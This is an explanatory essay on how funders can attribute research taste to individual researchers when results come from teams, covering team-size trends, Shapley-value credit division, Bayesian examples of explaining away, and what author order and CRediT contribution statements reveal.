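# Attributing Research Taste to Individuals When Teams and Labs Do the Work

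## What is research taste, and why does teamwork make it hard to trace?

Research taste is a researcher's judgement about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what the results mean. It differs from skill in carrying out the work, because a chemist with flawless technique can still spend ten years on a question that leads nowhere. Taste matters most to person-based funders, who give money to a chosen researcher and let them decide what to work on. These funders have no detailed plan to assess, so they are in effect paying for decisions the researcher has not yet made. Their main evidence about those decisions is the researcher's past results.

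Attribution means tracing a result, or a decision that led to it, to a particular person, and it is difficult because most results now come from teams. An outsider cannot tell from the findings of a five-author paper which author's judgement produced them. Attribution is harder in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Many alignment researchers work inside large companies, where managers and colleagues who are not listed as authors also steer the work.

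### Judgement and execution

Suppose a biologist wants to know why a cancer drug stops working in some patients. Deciding that this question is worth two years of work is a choice of problem. Deciding to compare tumour cells from before and after treatment, instead of breeding resistant cells in a dish, is experimental design. Judging whether one odd sample out of forty is contamination or a clue is interpretation. Growing the cells, sequencing them and writing the analysis code is execution. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) likewise separates taste from implementation to test AI systems.

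Practitioners rate taste highly but define it differently. John Schulman, in *How to do research*, an essay for machine-learning researchers, ranks the ability to choose the right problems above raw technical skill. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, treats selecting ideas as a separate skill and calls it "a huge multiplier on research impact". But Wei groups the design of experiments with their execution, and considers design typically straightforward. By that division, taste is little more than the choice of topic. A wider definition that includes experimental design suits a funder better, because many decisions remain open long after someone has picked the topic, and a grant to a person pays for all of them. Both essays give the opinions of experienced researchers and include no measurements.

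The parts of taste also differ in how much evidence they leave. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but it can take months or years to learn whether the problem was worth choosing. Someone ten years into a career may have chosen thousands of experiments but perhaps only a dozen problems, so the sample is small for the judgement most prized by funders who back people rather than projects. Someone else may have chosen some of those problems. People learn taste largely from mentors, and when a student's first project is well chosen, the supervisor often picked it.

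It may be impossible to judge taste without looking at results. A passage on "scientific taste" from an older book, reprinted in The Marginalian (2012), describes it as a feeling that a line of work is worth following, "perhaps without knowing why". But the passage adds, "How reliable one's feelings are can be determined only by the results." If so, a funder who wants to judge one person's taste must first work out which results that person's decisions brought about.

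### The case for funding people

The slogan "people, not projects" comes from the computer scientist Alan Kay. When he accepted an engineering prize with three colleagues, Kay (2004) looked back on two institutions in *The Power Of The Context*. ARPA, a US defence research agency, paid for much of the early work on interactive computing in the 1960s. Xerox PARC, a company laboratory in California, later built the Alto personal computer, Ethernet and the laser printer with a few dozen researchers. Kay attributes their success to funders who held a broad vision but did not derive specific goals from it, and so could support people who disagreed. Douglas Engelbart and John McCarthy had very different ideas of what interactive computing should be, and ideas from both men's projects survived. The funders looked for ability and self-motivation, and Kay thought conventional oversight was neither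 necessary nor really possible for researchers who had enough of both. Many projects failed, which Kay compares with the record of the baseball player Ty Cobb, who was among the best even though he failed in almost two thirds of his turns at bat.

In *Fund people not projects*, a comment in *Nature*, Ioannidis (2011) argues for funding scientists rather than projects because of problems with how grants work. Agencies that demand promises of specific results encourage either exaggeration or dull, predictable projects. Peer reviewers are so poor at ranking proposals that as many as a third of grants may be awarded effectively at random. And the research behind 30% of the pivotal papers by Nobel laureates in medicine, physics and chemistry had no direct funding. Ioannidis argues that an established scientist's career provides much more information than a single project. One model is the MacArthur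 Fellows Program, which at the time picked 20 to 30 people a year after close study of their work and gave each $500,000 over five years without requiring them to justify the spending.

Perhaps the best argument for funding researchers instead of projects is that projects almost never proceed as written. FEBS Network's *Fund the Research-er?* includes this observation in its list of points for and against each approach. Researchers write proposals before they have seen any of the results. When the first surprise arrives a few months in, they start spending the money according to their own judgement, whatever the proposal said. A funder of projects is therefore also betting on the researcher's taste, even though it spent most of the review assessing the proposal.

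Advocates of funding people rather than projects acknowledge limits to the approach. Ioannidis accepts that detailed proposals may be indispensable for clinical trials and large-scale collaborative research, and that peer assessment of careers works badly for young scientists with short records. The best evidence he could cite was a comparison in which investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people, published more high-impact papers than similar scientists on ordinary government grants. He warns that nobody can match scientists perfectly and that the institute's name may attract recognition. In his note *Fund people, not projects*, Andy Matuschak traces the slogan to Kay and summarises it as the view that talented people matter most and the details of a project much less. Matuschak doubts that funding people is always the best strategy and suspects that the answer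 varies by research area.

All of these arguments depend on inferring that a researcher whose past work had good results will produce more of them, perhaps in another place and with other colleagues. This inference assumes that the results came from good judgement, more than luck or hard work, and that the judgement was this researcher's. Debates about funding mostly concern how to recognise a good result and whether success lasts. Whose judgement it was gets less attention, although Ioannidis touches on the question by asking for publication metrics that adjust for co-authors.

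Kay's own essay casts doubt on that step. Remembering ARPA and PARC, Kay writes, "I think first of good will, even before brilliant people". Kay says a lifelong habit of playing with ideas produced nothing really interesting until contact with the ARPA community in graduate school, and compares the earlier years to a fish on land, which "still waves its fins". Kay calls the other three prizewinners indispensable to PARC, thanks several dozen more people, and recalls that a sixty-page history of one research group had no room for every influence on it. The essay can be read as advice to fund people who already have such a community around them, but it gives weaker support for picking one person out of a successful group and expecting the success to follow.

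### One paper, five authors

Suppose an AI lab publishes a paper by Adeyemi, Brandt, Castro, Dufour and Ekman, in that order. They report that a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, can identify the model's false answers. Other researchers adopt the method, and a funder wonders which of the five to back.

Ekman, who leads the team, proposed the project's question after a chance remark from a colleague in another group. Brandt spent two months training a probe on answers that the model gave under instructions to lie. Castro became convinced that the probe was only detecting the instruction, and persuaded the others to drop it over Brandt's objections. Adeyemi, who ran most of the experiments, then noticed during a routine check that a new probe worked on one version of the model but failed on another, and thought this was a bug. Dufour guessed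 that an extra stage of training explained the difference, and designed the large experiment that became the paper's main result. The experiment needed more computing power than the team had, and a research director turned down another team's request in order to provide it. After seeing the results, Ekman wanted to wait for a test on larger models, but Castro wanted to publish at once, and the lab's reviewers sided with Castro.

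| Decision | Who made it | Kind of judgement | Trace in the published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a probe can detect false answers | Ekman, prompted by an outside colleague | Choosing a problem | At most a line in the acknowledgements |
| Drop the first approach | Castro, against Brandt | Designing experiments | None |
| Treat the odd failure as a clue | Adeyemi saw it, Dufour explained it | Interpreting results | The finding, with no name beside it |
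| Grant the computing power | The research director | Choosing between problems | None |
| Publish now | Castro and the lab's reviewers | Judging what the results support | The date |

Castro's decision to abandon the first approach may have saved the project, but readers will never learn of it because papers describe what worked. The research director judged which of two problems deserved the lab's resources, but is not an author. Adeyemi and Dufour each supplied half of what looks from outside like a single insight, and they could honestly disagree about which half was harder. Spending two months on an approach that fails, as Brandt did, can be a sensible bet, and Brandt's next idea may be better than anyone else's, even though Brandt looks bad in this account.

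Even with the complete history, the funder couldn't tell from one paper whether Dufour's guess about the extra training came from deep understanding or luck. To judge Dufour's taste, the funder would want to know how many such guesses Dufour makes and how many turn out right, including the ones colleagues talked Dufour out of. Labs rarely keep such a record, and outsiders see only the author list.

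### The growth of teams

Cases like this used to be less common. Records of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents over five decades show how much teamwork has grown. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 by 2000. Social scientists wrote 17.5% of their papers in teams (two or more authors) in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. Even in mathematics, where people traditionally work alone and equipment costs almost nothing, the share of team papers rose from 19% to 57%. Team size grew in 170 of the 171 subfields of science and engineering. Only the arts and humanities remained mostly solo, with single authors still writing over 90% of papers.

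The citation advantage of team papers in science and engineering also grew, from an average of 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 to 2.1 times as many by 2000. Excluding self-citations lowers the ratio by only 5 to 10%. In the 1950s, the most cited papers were more likely to come from someone working alone, but by the end of the century a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. This doesn't prove that teamwork improves anyone's judgement, since ambitious problems may require more people and strong researchers may find co-authors more easily. Either way, it is awkward for funders, because the famous results that first draw attention to a researcher are the ones most likely to have several people behind them.

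Author lists kept growing after 2000. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports that computer science papers averaged 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. Papers with more than 20 authors remain rare, but their share across six fields rose from 0.41% in 2010–2014 to 0.97% in 2023–2025, according to *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026). Physics and astronomy had by far the highest share, at 3.8%.

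AI teams also often include people from different employers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted 44,832 AI preprints from 2025 by their authors' institutions. They identified 2,594 papers with company authors only and 7,441 with both company and university authors. They could not classify more than a third of the papers, so the totals are rough. Among papers with an identifiable company author, about three in four also had a university author. An outsider tracing a decision in such a paper may have to look inside two organisations with different habits about who sets the agenda and who gets named.

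The long decline in single-authored papers has partly reversed very recently. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that the single-author share of papers on the preprint server arXiv fell every year from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024. It then rose slightly to 11.2% in 2025 and reached 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 11.1% in the same quarter a year before. The share rose within all eight of arXiv's subject areas, so a change in the mix of fields cannot explain the increase. AI tools that do work once shared with co-authors are an obvious possible cause, though Alsudais did not test for one. The single-author share has not risen in experimental particle physics, where large collaborations run the instruments.

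Teams are also dividing work differently. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined 117,211 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, whose authors must state who did what. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, fewer team members took part in each task than the earlier trend predicted. The drop was particularly clear in conceptualization, the forming of a paper's ideas and aims. Most of the change occurred in newly formed teams, while teams whose members had all worked together before changed little. The journal's average team has shrunk only slightly, if at all. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports a fall from 6.54 to 6.06 authors between 2022 and 2025 where the first author was not a native English speaker, and no significant change for native speakers.

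These shifts could make attribution a little easier. A solo paper has only one human author to credit, and credit is easier to assign when two people shaped the idea than when five did. But five out of six new preprints on arXiv still have more than one author. The tools also add uncertainty, because a researcher may now get an idea, or the reason for dropping one, from a language model. A funder who backs people would want to know how much of the judgement was the researcher's.

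### The burden of knowledge

Expensive equipment partly explains why teams grew in physics and biology, but not why mathematicians and economists also began working together. Growth in the number of researchers explains little of the increase in science and engineering, where a doubling of a field's size is associated with only a 2% increase in average team size.

The leading explanation starts with how much a newcomer has to learn. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, points out that each generation of inventors starts out knowing nothing, while the knowledge they must master before adding to it keeps growing. They can respond by studying longer or by specializing, and specialists need colleagues.

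Jones turns this into a model. Picture the basic knowledge behind a technology as a circle. An inventor learns an arc of that circle with breadth *b*, and the knowledge has depth *D*, which can differ between technologies and grows as the technology advances. The cost of the inventor's education is

(*b* × *D*)^ε, with ε greater than zero,

so that both breadth and depth make training more expensive. People choose their field partly by what it will earn them, and they keep moving into the better-paid fields until crowding evens out expected incomes. At that point an education is worth equally much everywhere, and entrants to every field buy the same total amount of it. With *b* × *D* equal across fields, a field with twice the depth has inventors with half the breadth. An idea that draws on more of the circle than one arc covers then requires several people.

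US patent records from 1975 to 1999 support the prediction, although one might expect people in difficult fields to study longer. In 31 of 36 technology categories, from furniture to nuclear technology, inventors made their first invention at an average age of about 29. Team size ranged from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones also measured depth directly, by counting the earlier patents that each new patent cited, either directly or through other patents. Where this count was higher, teams were larger and inventors were more specialised.

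As knowledge deepens in every field, the model allows for people to both study longer and specialise more narrowly, and the records show both. The age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents, by about 6% per decade, and the average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 inventors. However, Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors searched for, and they were not a random sample. The measure of specialisation covers only people who invented alone. The patterns fit the theory well but don't rule out every other explanation.

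If Jones is right, team members know different things, which makes their judgement harder to separate than a larger team alone would. In the invented paper, Castro knew about training data and so could see that the first probe was detecting the instruction. Ekman may have been unable to check the argument and had to trust Castro. A later reference from Ekman praising Castro's taste would rest partly on that trust. Choosing a good problem also comes to depend on knowing what one's colleagues can do.

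Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Probably the only person in the world who did was Federico Faggin. Jones describes the microprocessor as one person's inspiration and several people's invention. The origin of an idea is rarely clearer than this, but a funder choosing between the three would still have had to guess whether Hoff would have succeeded without Faggin, or Faggin with somebody else's idea.

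## How much does a shared success say about one member of the team?

A funder who asks which of five authors was behind a result could be asking who deserves credit for it, whose absence would have changed it, or whose presence makes another success likely. These questions can have different answers. A funder who backs individuals mainly needs the answer to the last one, because the grant pays for future decisions.

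### Credit, difference and prediction

Credit is a judgement about what people deserve for past work. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025), which models how conventions for ordering authors develop, defines an author's contribution as the share of credit that a fully informed scientific community would give them. Time, originality and skill in interpretation might all count, with weights that vary by discipline. A complete history of the project would not settle those weights. Similarly, *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record can show where an AI tool influenced a person's work, but not whether that influence should reduce their professional credit.

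You can measure the difference someone made by comparing what happened with what would have happened without them. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* opens with a passage in which the philosopher William MacAskill recommends this test to people choosing how to do good: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done". The test gives odd answers about credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so the world would still have had it if one of them hadn't. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on measuring impact, points out that each man therefore made a difference of zero. Few people would conclude that Newton deserves no credit, and a funder who passed him over on that basis would have made a terrible mistake.

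Making a large difference doesn't guarantee a large share of the credit either. In *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, Behrle imagines a hundred workers who build a magic house that multiplies any grain inside it a hundredfold. Each brings a little mud or thatch, and the others could have finished the house without any one of them. Ninety-nine workers then bring one bushel of wheat each, and the last brings ten. The group would lose 1,000 bushels without the last worker, but only 100 without any one of the others. Behrle argues that the last worker still doesn't deserve ten times as much as the others, because the 1,000 bushels depend on a house that all hundred built. An AI lab's shared code, trained models and computing cluster are like the house, because they make everyone who uses them more productive and no single employee is responsible for them.

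How much a person affected a past result can be a poor guide to their judgement on future projects. In the invented paper on detecting false answers, the research director made a large difference by granting the computing power for the main experiment. If the director approves almost every such request, that decision is weak evidence of good judgement. Brandt made little difference to the final result but could still be the best choice of the five for a new project.

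Credit matters to a funder who awards prizes, and it affects how researchers behave. Gans and Murray (2016), in *Scientific Teamwork*, describe a model in which scientists co-author too often if outsiders give co-authors credit shares that add up to more than the whole. Difference matters when a funder asks whether a researcher would do the same work without the grant. Neither credit nor difference is a forecast of what the researcher will do next.

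### Why joint output has no single natural division

Economists speak of team production when they can observe only the group's output. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz made the idea famous in 1972 with the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. You can't tell from the total weight they load in a day how much either man contributed. Alchian and Demsetz argued that finding out may cost so much that employers measure effort and pay for that instead. Measuring effort works badly for research taste, since a decision that saves a project may take only an afternoon.

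*Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a reply to Alchian and Demsetz, distinguishes contributions that are hard to measure in practice from those that are impossible to separate because they create value only in combination. Meeting notes and dated drafts could make contributions to a research team easier to measure. They can't separate complementary contributions, where one member's work is worth more, or only worth something, because of another's.

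Suppose A alone would produce 4 units of value, B alone would produce nothing, and together they produce 10. Removing A loses all 10 units, and removing B loses 6. These losses add up to 16, more than the pair produced, because both include the 6 units that exist only when A and B work together. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988) notes that individual contributions measured this way add up to total output only in very special cases.

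Removal can also make unequal contributors look alike. In an example that Behrle takes from the philosopher Robert Northcott, one fertilizer adds 2 inches to a plant's height, another adds 4, and the two together add 14. Removing the weaker one reduces the added height by 10 inches, and removing the stronger one reduces it by 12, although the stronger one adds twice as much by itself.

The best-known way to make the shares add up is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It imagines the members joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. If A joins first, A adds 4 and B then adds 6. If B joins first, B adds nothing and A then adds 10. A's average is 7 and B's is 3, which add up to 10. For a team of *n* people, member *i* receives

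the sum, over every group *S* without *i*, of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *v* is the value a group would produce and |*S*| is its size. The first bracket is the share of joining orders in which exactly the people in *S* arrive before *i*.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole output, treats interchangeable members alike, and never cuts a member's share when the amount they add to each possible group stays the same or rises. Stovall (2021), in *Fair Compensation*, shows that an equal split, here 5 each, is the only rule that meets a different set of conditions: it distributes everything, treats identical workers alike, and ignores changes in one worker's productivity that leave the best possible total unchanged. The Shapley value is also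 the only rule that distributes everything and ensures that any two workers affect each other's pay by the same amount. In the example, that amount is 3, since B's presence raises A's share from 4 to 7 and A's presence raises B's from 0 to 3.

To calculate a Shapley value, you need to know what every possible group would have produced. Five authors can form 31 groups, and the funder has seen the output of only one. Someone must also decide what counts as output. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) compares ways to divide payment among publishers whose reporting supplies an AI system's answers. One rule splits the money equally, another pays whoever published a fact first, and a third pays for what other publishers could not supply. All three are Shapley values of slightly different games, so two people could both appeal to the Shapley value and still disagree about whether the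 first person to have an idea deserves all the credit.

The shares also depend on who counts as a member. Suppose A and B can produce nothing unless a research director grants them computing power. If the director counts as a third member, the shares become 4 for A, 2 for B and 4 for the director. A's share falls from 7 to 4 although A did the same work. *Shapley values* finds the same effect in an imagined vaccination campaign, where a charity's share falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 if the government counts as ten necessary agencies instead of one.

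Even undisputed Shapley values of 7 for A and 3 for B would not predict what either would produce outside the team. A funder who hired A to work alone would get 4 units, and one who hired B to work alone would get none. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an evaluation of a player's prospects, but those prospects are within a game whose payoffs are already known. A funder doesn't know how A would do with a new partner, or whether the team's 10 units were partly luck.

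### What one success reveals

Suppose each researcher has a 20% chance of having high taste, independent of their colleagues' taste. A project has a 50% chance of success if at least one member has high taste, and a 10% chance otherwise. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how a shared success becomes weaker evidence about each member as the team grows.

Among 1,000 researchers working alone, 200 have high taste and 100 of those succeed. Of the remaining 800, 80 succeed. So 100 of the 180 successes, or 56%, come from researchers with high taste. In a team of *n*, the chance that nobody has high taste is 0.8ⁿ, so the team succeeds with probability 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ. The chance that a given member has high taste and the team succeeds is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for a team of any size. The chance that a given member of a successful team has high taste is therefore 0.1 / (0.5 − 0.4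 × 0.8ⁿ).

| Team size | Chance before the project that someone on the team has high taste | Chance after one success that a given member has it | Chance that this member's next project succeeds if they work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 41% | 26% |
| 5 | 67% | 27% | 21% |
| 10 | 89% | 22% | 19% |

A researcher about whom the funder knows nothing would succeed alone 18% of the time. Learning that the researcher was on a team of ten that succeeded once raises that forecast by less than one percentage point. Almost any team of ten would include someone with high taste, so the team's success is unsurprising, and it doesn't indicate who that person is.

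A more impressive result would not help much. If success required at least one author with high taste, a solo success would prove that the author had it, and the estimate for each member of a pair would rise to 56%. For a member of a team of ten, it would still be 22%. A funder who is certain that a famous ten-author result wasn't luck still can't tell which authors have high taste.

### One good member or all of them

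The example assumes that one good member is enough. Johari, Kamble and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration vs. Exploitation in Team Formation for Collaborative Work*, call this the "strongest link" case and contrast it with the "weakest link" case, where every member must be good. They studied how an online labour platform should pair freelancers when it observes only each pair's results. The strongest-link case fits jobs that need one expert to do the planning but less skill to carry it out. The weakest-link case fits a website that needs one person to build the part users see and another to build the part that runs on the server.

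Suppose now that a pair has a 0.5 chance of success if both members have high taste, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. The same success is then different evidence about one member, especially once the funder learns something about the partner.

| What the funder knows after one success by a pair | Chance that the other member has high taste, if one good member is enough | The same chance, if both must be good |
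|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the partner | 41% | 31% |
| The partner has high taste | 20% | 56% |
| The partner lacks high taste | 56% | 20% |

If one good member is enough, a partner with high taste accounts for the success, and the estimate for the other member returns to the original 20%. This is called explaining away. Finding faulty wiring after a barn burns down, for example, makes careless smoking a less likely cause. If both members must be good, the partner's high taste means the result depended on the other member, so the estimate for that member rises.

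Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property that decides whether learning that one member of a successful pair has high taste raises or lowers the estimate for the other. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the pair's chance of success when none, one or both of its members have high taste. The estimate falls if *p*₀ × *p*₂ is smaller than *p*₁², and rises if it is larger. With *p*₀ at 0.1 and *p*₂ at 0.5, the switch comes when *p*₁ is about 0.22, so the estimate falls unless having one high-taste member adds little to the pair's chance of success. It need not fall all the way back to its level before the success. If *p*₀ stays at 0.1, *p*₁ is 0.5 and *p*₂ is 0.7, learning that the partner has high taste lowers the estimate from 43% to 26%.

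People tend to make too little of this adjustment. Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, told participants that a light turns on if at least one of two coins lands heads. In one version, the first coin had a 20% chance of heads and the second had a 10% chance. If the light is on, the chance that the first coin landed heads is 71%, but it should drop back to 20% once participants learn that the second coin landed heads. Participants lowered their estimates by an average of 14 percentage points instead of 51. A funder who reasons the same way would overrate an unknown researcher for a success shared with someone of proven taste, at least where one good member is enough for the team to succeed.

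But strong researchers tend to work with other strong researchers, a tendency called sorting. Suppose that half the partners of high-taste researchers also have high taste, while the overall rate stays at 20%. If one good member is enough, the estimate after a success is 45%, and learning that the partner has high taste now raises it to 50%. The success adds nothing in that case, because the partner's taste alone would have justified 50%. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar reversal with two kinds of mosquito that rarely bite but nearly always bite together. Finding one bite makes the other more likely, even though either could explain a patient's fever.

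One project can involve both rules. Castro's argument against the first probe needed only one person with good judgement, provided the others listened. The paper's central insight needed both Adeyemi's observation and Dufour's explanation. The specialisation Jones describes probably makes the weakest-link rule more common, since a specialist's colleagues may be unable to catch a mistake. The quality of the result may also be a clue to who contributed. In another model by Gans and Murray, the best papers need a substantial contribution from both authors, while the lead scientist could have produced a merely good one alone. If so, an outstanding joint paper is good evidence about both authors, but a merely good paper leaves the junior author's part in doubt.

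### Repeated successes and changing teams

A funder learns more from a second success, but how much more depends on who shared it. If one good member is enough, two successes with the same partner raise the estimate for each member to 52%. Further successes by the same pair can never raise it above 56%, because their record shows only that at least one of them has high taste. Two successes with different partners raise the estimate for the person in both teams to 66%, and a third success with another new partner raises it to 84%.

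These figures assume that the funder also knows about the failures. Four failed projects, each with a different new partner, would bring the 66% back down to 21%. Publication lists rarely include failed projects.

If both members must be good for a team to do well, two successes with the same partner imply a 59% chance that a member is good, compared with 45% for two successes with different partners. But someone who is probably good won't necessarily do well in every team. After two successes together, the pair has a 30% chance of succeeding again. If one member leaves to work with an unknown partner, the chance is 15%, barely above the 12% for two unknown people. A funder who believed this rule applied would do better to back the pair than to pick one of them.

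How people move between teams also matters. Meyer (1994), in *The Dynamics of Learning with Team Production*, analysed a firm that sees only the output of projects shared by junior and senior staff. When juniors split their time between two projects, the firm learns less about the juniors than when each works on one, but more about the seniors. A young researcher who contributes a little to many papers may therefore leave a record from which others learn more about the senior co-authors.

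*Online Team Formation under Different Synergies* (Eichhorn, Banerjee and Kempe, 2022) studies how to pair people of unknown ability over many rounds. Trying more new pairings speeds up learning about individuals, but it loses more output along the way than keeping successful pairs together. A lab that wants results therefore has good reason to leave a successful team alone, even though a few changes of partner would show an outsider, such as a funder, much more about each member.

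## What do author lists and contribution statements show about who made the decisions?

A funder can easily check a paper's author list and, in many journals, its contribution statement, a note on which author did what. But authors write these to share out credit and responsibility, and they seldom record who chose between two experiments or who wanted to stop.

### What the order of names means

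In biology, the first author usually did most of the experiments and the last author runs the laboratory. Technicians, students and others who did less appear in between. Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues (2016) describe this custom in *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*, and add that the head of a laboratory typically signs every article the laboratory produces. The last position therefore shows who had authority over the work, but not whether that person chose the problem or only commented on the draft.

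Computer science has a similar custom of listing the person who did most of the work first and a senior adviser last. In the hypothetical paper on detecting false answers, readers would assume that Adeyemi did most of the work and Ekman led it, which is roughly right. But Castro, who persuaded the team to drop the first approach, and Dufour, who explained the odd failure, would look like helpers.

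Economists and very large collaborations often list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed more. *Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research* (Thelwall, 2019) searched 67.6 million journal articles and found 3,927 groups of at least 20 authors who repeatedly published together. About 22% of these groups used nearly perfect alphabetical order, and another 38% used it for part of the list. In medicine, for example, the main contributors often appear at the start and end of the list, with everyone else in alphabetical order between them. Thelwall concludes that evaluators cannot identify individual contributions in the huge alphabetical collaborations of physics and astronomy. *Measuring co-authorship and networking-adjusted scientific impact* (Ioannidis, 2008) found that about a third of a sample of highly cited physicists worked routinely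 in enormous collaborations and had written few or no papers as first author.

Some teams mark two or more authors as equal contributors, usually with an asterisk. This could mean that they shared every task, that they did different tasks of similar weight, such as having the idea and making it work, or that they couldn't agree on who should come first. A funder can safely conclude only that the order of those names doesn't show who contributed more.

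In *Authorship and contribution disclosures*, Sauermann and Haeussler (2017) compared author order with contribution statements in more than 12,000 *PLOS ONE* articles. The two often did not match, according to a summary from Georgia Tech, and the statements gave little information about how much effort each author had made. Sauermann and Haeussler also surveyed about 6,000 corresponding authors, who deal with the journal for their teams. Respondents found the statements helpful for learning about an author's specific skills, The Hospitalist reports, but still relied on author order to judge who had done the most and deserved the most credit. Only a minority found the statements more useful than the order.

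### The fourteen roles of CRediT

Journals began printing contribution statements in the late 1990s, and for more than a decade each used its own categories. In 2015, a partnership of medical journals and standards organisations established the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021, *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*). Nine of its 14 roles mainly cover carrying out, writing up or administering the work: investigation, software, data curation, validation, visualization, original drafting, reviewing and editing, project administration, and funding acquisition. The other five come closer to research taste.

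| CRediT role | What it covers | Example from the invented paper | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas, and forming or developing the research goals | Ekman's question, Dufour's explanation | Which idea, and who chose it over others |
| Methodology | Designing methods and creating models | Brandt's first probe, Dufour's large experiment | Which design failed |
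| Formal analysis | Applying statistical or computational techniques to the data | Adeyemi's routine check | Who realised what the odd result meant |
| Resources | Providing materials, computing resources or other tools | The research director's grant of computing power | Which other project lost out |
| Supervision | Oversight and leadership of the research | Ekman's leadership of the team | Which decisions the supervisor made |

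The 14 roles don't include interpretation, although judging what results mean is a large part of taste. They also don't include stopping a line of work, so Castro would have to describe ending the work on the first probe as methodology or conceptualization.

Conceptualization is the closest match to choosing a problem, but its definition includes the "evolution of overarching research goals and aims", so anyone who helped to change a project's direction can honestly claim it. The invented paper's five authors could all do so, even Brandt, whose failed attempt changed what the others looked for. *Dataset for a full-year time series characterization of separately collected organic fraction*, a study of household waste in Germany by Sailer, Eichermüller and colleagues, credits six of its seven authors with conceptualization. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show who decided to compare rural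 with urban regions.

Some journals let authors state how much each of them contributed. In *Effective management of recurrent Doege–Potter syndrome with somatostatin‐analogues*, a medical case report with eight authors, Schöler, Storz and colleagues list one author as "lead" for conceptualization and two others as "equal". The lead presumably did the most, but the labels don't show whether the other two were equal to the lead or only to each other.

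The conceptualization label can also miss the person who had the idea. Bianchini and Coroama used CRediT statements to study changing teamwork, and the table of roles in their own paper credits both of them with conceptualization. In the acknowledgements, they thank Henry Sauermann, co-author of the 2017 study, for suggesting over coffee that CRediT data could show how AI has affected scientific teams, and they write that their research originated from this idea. Sauermann is not an author, so he does not appear in the table, and a funder looking for people who spot good questions would find him only by reading the acknowledgements.

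### How many authors share the idea

Before adopting CRediT, the PLOS journals sorted contributions into five main categories, one of which was "conceived and designed the experiments". Larivière and colleagues collected statements from 87,002 PLOS articles published between 2008 and 2013, with 632,799 authorships (one author on one paper). In 45.6% of these authorships, the author had helped to conceive and design the experiments. The shares were similar for performing the experiments (49.3%), analysing the data (50.6%) and writing the paper (45.5%).

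Senior researchers did more of the conceptual tasks, and younger ones did more of the technical tasks. First and last authors took part in more tasks than middle authors. About a quarter of authors in mathematics and physics did all five tasks, compared with 10% or fewer in biomedical research and clinical medicine. A credit for conceiving the work is less informative when nearly everyone on the team has one.

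Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Do more heads imply better performance*, used the same category to identify "thought leaders" in 141,550 PLOS papers. They included middle authors partly because Sauermann and Haeussler had found them increasingly involved in generating ideas. On average, 54% of a paper's authors qualified, even after Zhao and colleagues excluded papers in which every author did everything. Among two-author teams, both authors had conceived the work in 5,651 cases and only one had in 1,905. Adding the share of thought leaders to a statistical model that predicted citations from team size, field, year and other characteristics barely improved it, raising the variation explained from 15.30% to 15.31%.

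Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) tried to find a clearer hierarchy in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*. They took 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, and grouped the 25 most common activities by how often the same person did them. They classed conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing as lead roles, and the rest, such as collecting data or commenting on drafts, as support roles. The L-ratio is the number of authors in lead roles divided by the total number of authors, so a five-author paper with two leads has an L-ratio of 0.4.

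Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the roles in another 16.4 million papers. *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams* (2022), a companion paper by the same three researchers, describes the clues they used, including each author's position in the list, career length and past citations, and how far the paper's references and topics overlap with the author's earlier work. The network had a precision of 0.79, so about one in five of the authors it classed as leads had no lead role in the team's own statement. It also picked out 31 of the 39 laureates among the 171 authors on 30 Nobel-winning papers. But a prize committee may not credit the people who contributed most.

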